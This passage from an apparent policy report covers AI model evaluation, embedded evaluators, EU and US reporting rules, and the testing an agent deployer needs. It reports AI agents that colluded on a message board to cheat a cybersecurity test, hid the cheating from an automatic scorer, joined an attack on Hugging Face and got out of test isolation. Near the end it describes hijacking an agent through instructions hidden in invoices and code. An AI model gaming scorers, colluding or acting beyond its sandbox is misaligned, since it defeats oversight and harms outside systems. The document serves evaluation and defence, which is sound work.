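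Repeating a few tests on the released model is cheaper, but a small sample can miss a large change. Suppose an early version solves 10 of 40 hacking puzzles and the released version solves 16. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the success rates is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/40 + 0.40 × 0.60/40) = 0.20

The observed difference is 0.15, so the testers can't tell whether the model has changed. With 400 puzzles and the same success rates, the margin would be 0.06, and the change would be clear.

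Developers also release new models while outsiders are still reviewing the old ones. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgments concern Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the 16 weeks between that date and the review's publication.

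A test just before release may also come too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the activity came from an internal model that was not about to be released. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

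### When tests reached real systems

Testing a model without safeguards gives a better estimate of its abilities but makes the test more dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that tests had reached real outside systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

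In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the testers relied on isolation that turned out to be incomplete. Anthropic's models reached the open internet from environments that should have had no connection to it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic traced this to a misconfiguration by a third party. When one organisation supplies the model and another runs the environment, each may assume that the other has checked the isolation. OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes but communicated through an internal service they could all reach.

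The fullest outside account of the OpenAI case is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, which included the agents' raw reasoning.

According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that started the board had concluded that its task had no legitimate solution, so faulty test tasks can create safety problems as well as misleading scores. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They tried hard to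 hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The investigation left major questions open because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrow scope. It did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also could not look into OpenAI's reports that agents had used similar message boards during training from May onwards and that its own systems remained compromised after 13 July.

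They also had little time. OpenAI first allowed them two days on site, then invited them back twice. If all three had read transcripts for eight hours a day on all six days, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

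OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain it, but investigators then couldn't run experiments to test what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances. In future incidents, a developer could keep the model in a secure environment where investigators can still use it.

OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and built a decoy test, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic reviewed its past evaluation runs, and METR began investigating the company's incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers in charge. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

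### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, ideally with access similar to an employee's, and can follow a model through training and internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

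The main argument for embedding evaluators is that a developer can't make all the relevant evidence public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can examine this material privately and publish their conclusions. They can also talk to employees, who may know about problems that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about.

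Anthropic started with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted information.

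Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

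| Assessor | Task | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with limits on using what staff tell them |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring | Narrower scope than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
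| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff can, from early December, use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read their raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, and Transluce can disclose whether these meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

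The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because one such model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

Apollo Research's team faces a different restriction, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The team can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits essential to the arrangement.

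### How independent are they?

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise, and the evidence supports him. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

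Permission to interview employees also helps little if they are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make evaluators' interviews less reliable whichever account is right.

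Financial ties create other conflicts of interest. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against other significant commercial ties of this kind. Accenture may do careful work, but if it offended Anthropic, it would risk the joint business as well as the evaluation fee. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

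Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that the assessments can't be truly independent while OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. That is a fair objection to the word "independent", but the findings can still have value. METR depends on Anthropic for access, yet its November review contradicted Anthropic's view that its July models were below the early-warning threshold. That investigation lasted 11 weeks, so it must have begun before the September pledges and can't show how well the new arrangements work. OpenAI's assessors haven't yet published anything under their new arrangements.

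Evaluators may also have too little influence over what the company does. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings barely affect development decisions. None of the published terms requires OpenAI or Anthropic to delay a model because an evaluator objects.

Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Every outside evaluator should do the same. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an evaluator looked for a problem and found nothing or didn't have the access to look for one.

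## What must the report tell a regulator?

A regulator needs to know whether a model's risk is acceptable, what evidence supports that conclusion, what would change it, and how to check it. Evaluators inside a company can resolve doubts by asking an employee or rerunning a test. A regulator oversees many companies and usually starts from their written reports, so those reports need enough detail for an outsider to find the weak points.

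The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists in detail what such a report should contain. It sets out ten commitments for developers that sign. The seventh is to give the European AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market.

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of widespread harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the chapter to meet these duties, but they can also choose other appropriate methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so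 the AI Office can still find that a company that signed it has not complied.

Every signatory must analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum's members had converged on areas close to the first three, so a company whose framework covers only those has to add manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter, as a minimum standard, may also shape what people expect of developers outside the EU.

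### What goes into a Model Report

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Model description | Architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, expected uses, the versions on offer, and how the company intends the model to behave |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risk is acceptable, when that reasoning would fail, and how the company made the decision |
| Risk analysis | Estimates of probability and severity, test methods and results, comparisons with people, samples from the tests |
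| Safeguards and security | What the company has put in place, the limitations of its safeguards, and which attackers its security should stop |
| Plans | How the company expects to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ |
| External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having used no outside evaluator |
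| Changes in the risk landscape | Developments that affect how risks should be managed, such as new training techniques |

The Code's examples for the last row include written reasoning that is harder for people to read. A signatory whose model, like Astra, reveals less in its reasoning than its predecessor did would therefore have to report the change to the AI Office, even if the model behaved well in every test.

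Much of this has some precedent in company documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. But a passage in a policy commits a company to much less than a report to a regulator that can impose fines does.

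### Why the company thinks the risk is acceptable

The Code lets each signatory define its own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and sets no maximum level of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The signatory must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often don't explain why a limit is where it is, and this requirement addresses that gap.

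The company must then leave a safety margin between its estimate and its limit. The margin must cover improvements in the model after testing, abilities the tests failed to bring out, and safeguards that somebody might get around. In the Shanghai CyBench test, for example, the best model scored 25%, and sampling error alone took the top of the range to the 40% limit. Adding ten points for abilities the test failed to bring out would put the cautious estimate at about 50%, which is over the limit, and a regulator could not tell this from the 25% score alone.

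The Code requires an "appropriate" margin without giving a number, which is understandable because the right margin for a hacking test would make no sense for a survey of staff. But two companies with identical results could then reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the Code. The AI Office can judge between them only if both show how they calculated their margins.

Like a safety case, the report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This gives the regulator a list of events to watch for.

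### What counts as good evidence

Appendix 3 of the Code sets three standards for tests. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the conditions of the test, with enough tasks, repeated runs and no test material in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions. A hacking test could be internally valid and reproducible but still lack external validity if its puzzles look nothing like a real network.

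The company's elicitation must at least match what the attackers in its threat scenario could do. It must also match how customers will use the model, including any tools. A company worried about professional criminals therefore can't rely on a single short run with a basic prompt.

Testers also need enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, whereas Apollo Research had three days with Astra. The 20 days are not a fixed minimum, but they give the AI Office a reason to ask why a company allowed much less.

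Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well as their own teams. They can skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's definition of independence excludes anyone who depends on the company financially, operationally or through management. Accenture might find it hard to qualify because of its joint business with Anthropic.

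The AI Office also gets some of the raw material. For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five random samples of what went into the model and what came out. Reading even a few can reveal a broken task or a model that gave up early. Five are too few to find rare problems, though. If a model cheated in 5% of its runs, the chance that five random samples would include at least one such run is:

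1 - 0.95^5 = 23%

The AI Office would need 59 samples to raise this to 95%. It can ask for more samples, and the company must volunteer any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. But the company can only volunteer runs it notices, so the AI Office would be wise to request large samples for the tests that a decision depends on.

### Access for evaluators after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models already on the market. This includes the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning these versions produce. Signatories may apply stricter selection and security rules to more sensitive access, and must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt from this requirement too.

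The publication rules are much friendlier to evaluators than the contracts OpenAI has used for pre-release testing, which require its written approval to publish. A signatory normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow rules such as protecting user data and not disrupting the service. These protections remove much of the legal risk that speakers at the 2024 workshop complained about. However, an "adequate" number of evaluators is vague, and a company could interpret it as two or twenty.

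### When the answer changes

A Model Report can go out of date within weeks, so the Code requires an update whenever a company has reasonable grounds to think the report's justification has been materially undermined. These grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, new tools that make the model more capable, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

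For its most capable models on the market, a company must update the report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. This deadline doesn't apply if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Even if the model hasn't changed, the company may still have to update the report under the general rule when outsiders find better ways to elicit the model's abilities.

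Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it must normally send an initial report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. A full explanation can follow. This order makes sense because a regulator may need to warn others long before anyone knows why the model behaved as it did.

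The Code has a significant gap for models that a company uses only internally, because the duty to submit a Model Report starts when a model goes on the market. Reports on other models would give the AI Office some indirect information about them, since those reports must cover development plans and any use of a model to build or test others. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover certain internal models directly.

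### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Full text | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text, except for redactions required by national security laws | A summary on the same condition, with high-level results and safeguards |
| Test inputs and outputs | At least five random samples per relevant test, and more on request | No requirement |
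| Detailed description of the architecture | On request | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Initial, intermediate and final reports | No requirement |

Companies can remove material from the public summary if publishing it would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. A reader could therefore see a short, reassuring summary of a report that gave the AI Office serious reasons for doubt. Samwald and colleagues don't require the summary to list what the company has left out, though a good summary would.

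A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline. In the meantime, the AI Office gets an interim version with the reasons for proceeding and any changes in the risk landscape. This version contains the company's conclusion but little of the evidence, so for up to three weeks customers may be using a model whose test results the regulator hasn't seen.

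### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, The Next Web, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million.

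The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The second set also covered copyright. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

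cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on reporting by Euronews, the Commission had found the two companies' voluntary accounts of their test incidents inadequate. It had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty at that point.

A breach may be hard to prove, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Experts cited by Hardwareluxx therefore think the Act doesn't cover these incidents. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. That argument is reasonable, because the exemption seems designed for tests that stay in the laboratory, but no court appears to have settled the question.

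On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also threatened stronger action, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

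### Reporting laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Every report must cover basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions as far as possible and keep the unredacted version for five years.

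SB 53 gives the public more than the EU Code guarantees, because publication doesn't depend on whether a summary is "necessary". But it gives the regulator much less. It doesn't require random samples, elicitation details, human baselines or the conditions under which a conclusion would fail, so a company could comply with a few paragraphs that no expert could check.

California does better on internal models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Ideally, a regulator would get both this early notice and the detail of an EU Model Report.

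New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit could make up for a public report that lacks detail, but only if the auditors can examine test runs and question the company's reasoning. If they only confirm that the company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass.

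### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

None of these laws specifies how to write up a single test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a standard for doing so, which they developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

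- Threat relevance: what the test measures, which threat scenario it informs, what scores would show that a model has or lacks the capability, and an example question with an answer.
- Construction and grading: the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers, and how reliable the graders are.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they tried to bring out its full ability.
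- Performance: scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how people perform on the same test, or another comparison if a human one isn't feasible.
- Interpretation: the conclusion, what would have changed it, near-term forecasts, the time available to consider the results before release, and any disagreements.

Not every criterion applies to every test. Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting both. For example, a report that states a margin of error earns half a point for uncertainty, and a full point if it also gives the number of runs and labels the figures clearly.

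The information has to be in the report itself. A company loses marks for leaving out the human score on a benchmark, even if the original paper on the benchmark gives it. A regulator reviewing a dozen tests would otherwise have to find a dozen papers.

STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a company could earn full marks by thoroughly describing a badly designed experiment. A high score means only that readers have the information they need to judge the test, and a regulator would be wrong to treat it as a sign that the model is safe.

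### How published reports score

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. But no single test came close to meeting all 16. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

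These counts include criteria that earned half a point as well as those that earned a full point, so OpenAI's 11 out of 20 could mean a score anywhere from 27.5% to 55%, depending on how many criteria it met in full.

Some omissions affect the conclusion a reader would draw. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests that the newer model was no more dangerous. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. The test's creators later recommended a harder format that requires the model to find all the correct answers, and on that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but readers also needed to know that this choice could hide an improvement.

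Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. One of those comparisons is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, a regulator who learns that a model is about as good as an expert would ask very different questions from one who learns only that it is somewhat better than the company's last model.

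All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete results that would have overturned its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions test factual recall or the ability to plan.

The three companies were among the most open, so the rest of the industry was probably worse. But the study covers only three reports, which are more than a year old, and its authors also helped to write the standard. They judged each criterion together and invited the companies to object, and they accept that other reviewers might disagree with some scores. Their impression is that reports have become more detailed.

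Inconsistent formats make the regulator's job harder still. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, analysed documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. They also scored 50 models against their own transparency framework for less than $3 in total. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. Such cheap scoring could help a regulator find missing sections, but an expert still has to decide whether the existing sections contain enough information to check the claims.

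### One test, filled in

McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend their standard to areas such as cybersecurity fairly easily. The following entry applies the standard's main items to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's CyBench experiment of July 2025. The laboratory had no duty to follow the standard, which came out a month later.

| Item | Entry | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A person with some knowledge uses a model to attack known weaknesses | Yes |
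| Questions and scoring | 40 puzzles from four competitions; the model must find a hidden string and gets up to three answers | Yes |
| Model version | Best result from DeepSeek-R1-0528, out of 18 models | Yes |
| Safeguards during the test | Closed models ran behind their vendors' interfaces, which the laboratory couldn't inspect | Partly |
| Elicitation | One run of 30 messages per puzzle, with standard hacking tools and internet access | Basic details |
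| Result | 10 of 40 solved (25%) | Yes |
| Margin of error | 14.2% to 40.2% (95% Wilson interval, calculated here from the published score) | No |
| Other conditions | Three models ran in two modes | Partly |
| Human comparison | The time the first human team took on each puzzle, but no human success rate under the same limits | Partly |
| Conclusion | No model crossed the yellow line, though the chapter adds that the laboratory can't rule it out | Yes, but the summary omits the doubt |
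| What would have changed it | 17 or more puzzles solved | Partly: no reason for this limit, which the laboratory based on its test results |

The laboratory deserves credit for providing most of the entry, and a reader can find the experiment's main weakness from the elicitation row alone. Some gaps would take much more work to fill than others. Calculating the margin of error takes minutes, but explaining the limit would require a proper analysis of how much a model at that level helps an attacker. Measuring a human success rate would require recruiting people and paying them to solve puzzles.

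Even a complete entry wouldn't make up for the weak elicitation. A regulator who wanted to know what the models could do with more time would have to ask for another test, and could start by requesting transcripts of the runs that reached the message limit.

### What detail costs

The time needed to write all this down is a weak reason to leave it out. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. A team that has run a careful test already knows how many questions it used and what the prompt was. The burden is greater for a small company, and the EU Code lets small and medium-sized signatories give less detail. Reporting becomes burdensome mainly when it exposes work the company never did, such as testing people for comparison.

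Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding details. A detailed account of elicitation may show competitors how to get more out of their own models, and a description of the architecture certainly could. But the regulator can receive this material in confidence, so the developer can protect it by limiting who else reads it. The number of runs and the margin of error would be of little use to a competitor, so trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding them.

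Hazardous information needs the most care, because people can learn something from even a test question about modifying a pathogen. A company can black out the names of the organism and the method and still show how difficult the question is. Publishing one question out of a hundred does little damage to the test, even if that question ends up in training data.

When publishing even a redacted version would be dangerous, STREAM lets a company show the details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. The statement's value depends on how good the review was, so a useful one would specify what the reviewer examined, for how long, and whether they agreed with the company's interpretation. Readers learn almost nothing from a statement that only confirms the reviewer saw the material.

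Giving everything to a regulator and little to the public would protect secrets best, but it relies on a small staff to catch every mistake. Outsiders find errors when they have the material. METR discovered the miscounted survey in Anthropic's report only because it saw the private details, and anyone can spot the contradiction in the second Shanghai report because the laboratory published both its results table and its text. McCaslin and colleagues also cite older industries, in which the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years and Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests. Fuller reporting would have helped more with Vioxx, since a company that rigs a test can still describe it in convincing detail.

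For most tests, the public report should include the number and type of questions, the number of runs, the margin of error, the comparison with humans and the result that would have changed the conclusion. Full prompts, transcripts and dangerous questions can go to the regulator or an independent reviewer, provided the public version lists what was left out and who has seen it.

A company that admits doubt may attract more trouble than one that writes vaguely, and no template can remove that risk. According to cash.ch, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. That principle is fair, and the Code likewise allows a company to proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. But if regulators act only on what companies admit, companies will learn to admit less. The AI Office can counter this by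 treating a missing margin of error or an unexplained limit as a reason to investigate, so that a vague report brings at least as much scrutiny as a candid one.

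## What does a deployer need from the report?

A deployer has to decide whether a model is acceptable in its own product, with its own users, tools and permissions, while a regulator asks whether the model should be on the market at all. The answers can differ, because a model that is useless for building weapons may still pay a forged invoice, a failure that a report on severe risks won't cover. It is also possible that a product is safe even though its model has strong hacking skills, for example if the product only lets the model sort photographs.

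### What the report has to specify

A deployer needs to know the test conditions behind each published finding, because it can rely on the finding only as far as its own conditions match them.

| Information | Why it matters to a deployer |
|---|---|
| Exact version and settings | The same model can behave differently in another version or at another setting |
| Where each safeguard runs | Filters on the developer's servers don't protect a copy that runs elsewhere |
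| Tools and permissions in the test | Results for an agent that could only read files reveal little about one that can spend money |
| Known failures | The deployer can test for these first |
| Uses outside the tested range | Nobody has evidence about these, so the deployer has to produce it |
| Notice of changes | The deployer has to know when to repeat its tests |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) handles the first two rows well. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI tested a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. It reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had lowered the scores. It disclosed that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without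 a special prompt from Z.ai.

The second Shanghai report, by Liu and colleagues, is less precise about model versions. It gives a dated version of GPT-5.2 but lists two other closed models only as "Gemini-3-Pro" and "Grok-4". If a vendor later changes the model behind such a name, a deployer can't tell which version the laboratory tested.

CAISI also separates model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals, from system-level ones, such as filters that run outside the model. It switched off the system-level safeguards of US models to measure their full capability, then tested safeguards on the publicly available versions. The safeguard results apply only if the customer accesses the model with the same filters in place.

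A deployer that retrains a model can invalidate the developer's results. Liu and colleagues found that 1–5% bad training data was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas. Even a company that retrains a model only to teach it the company's product names should therefore repeat the honesty tests afterwards.

### An agent with email, code and payments

A company might consider using GPT-6 Astra as an agent to handle supplier invoices, which would involve reading the accounts inbox, repairing the billing software and paying bills. It would find an encouraging result in OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra never attacked a decoy placed near its assigned hacking task, whereas its predecessor did so in more than half of its runs. The company would like to conclude that Astra respects limits.

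| Condition in OpenAI's test | Condition in the company | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A particular version of Astra and particular settings | Whatever the company selects | Yes, if the company matches them |
| A very hard hacking problem | Routine invoices and software repairs | No |
| Two planted services as the temptation | Passwords in emails, a bank account, customer records | No |
| Misbehaviour that the model starts itself | Misbehaviour that a stranger requests by email | No |

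The finding is still some evidence of restraint, and a model is probably less likely to misbehave on routine invoices than on an almost impossible puzzle. But the last row concerns a different danger, agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an invoice could include a line telling the agent to replace the supplier's bank details. CAISI warns that agents face this risk when they process emails, websites and code repositories. Two of the company's three tools therefore expose it to attack, and the third gives attackers a reason to try.

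CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment shows how to test for hijacking. The model worked in a simulated office while CAISI planted attacks in emails, calendar events and documents to try to make it carry out four malicious tasks. For each combination of task and route, CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that an attack that succeeded by chance on the first set wouldn't inflate the result.

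None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks against each model, with one malicious task and one route. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. The agent had no bank account or code repository in either experiment. To test payments, the company could start with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that includes a simulated banking environment. CAISI used it to test the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but results for a model that old don't apply to Astra.

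The company therefore has to run at least five tests itself, on a copy of its systems with no real money:

1. Hijacking by email. Staff send forged invoices that ask the agent to change bank details or forward passwords. They use public attacks and others written for this particular agent.
2. Hijacking through code. They hide instructions in the comments and documentation of outside software that the agent reads.
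3. Attacks across tools. An email persuades the agent to edit the billing software, which later releases a payment. Separate tests of each tool would miss this.
4. Rules under pressure. The company forbids payments to new suppliers, then assigns a task that the agent can finish only by making one.
5. Ordinary mistakes. The agent processes old invoices, and the company compares its duplicate and incorrect payments with those of its staff.

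The fourth test should use the exact instructions the agent will have at work, because Astra's attacks on outside targets in the UK institute's tests almost stopped once the instructions explicitly forbade internet access. But clear rules aren't always enough. Liu and colleagues found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection against unsafe habits in agents that build up memory and tools. If the invoice agent keeps a memory, the company should repeat the test after the agent has been working for a while.

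A clean result also needs careful interpretation. Suppose the company sends 300 forged invoices and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, that would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the rate is probably below 1%. But it could still be close to 1%. If criminals then sent 100 similar invoices a year, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 - 0.99^100 = 63%

More tests would narrow the estimate, but restricting the agent's permissions is probably cheaper. The agent could prepare payments while an employee approves any new or changed bank details, and it could propose software changes without being able to install them. A hijacker would then have to fool a person as well as the agent. The amount of approval worth requiring depends on the size of the company's payments, which no developer's report can cover.

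### When the deployer runs the model itself

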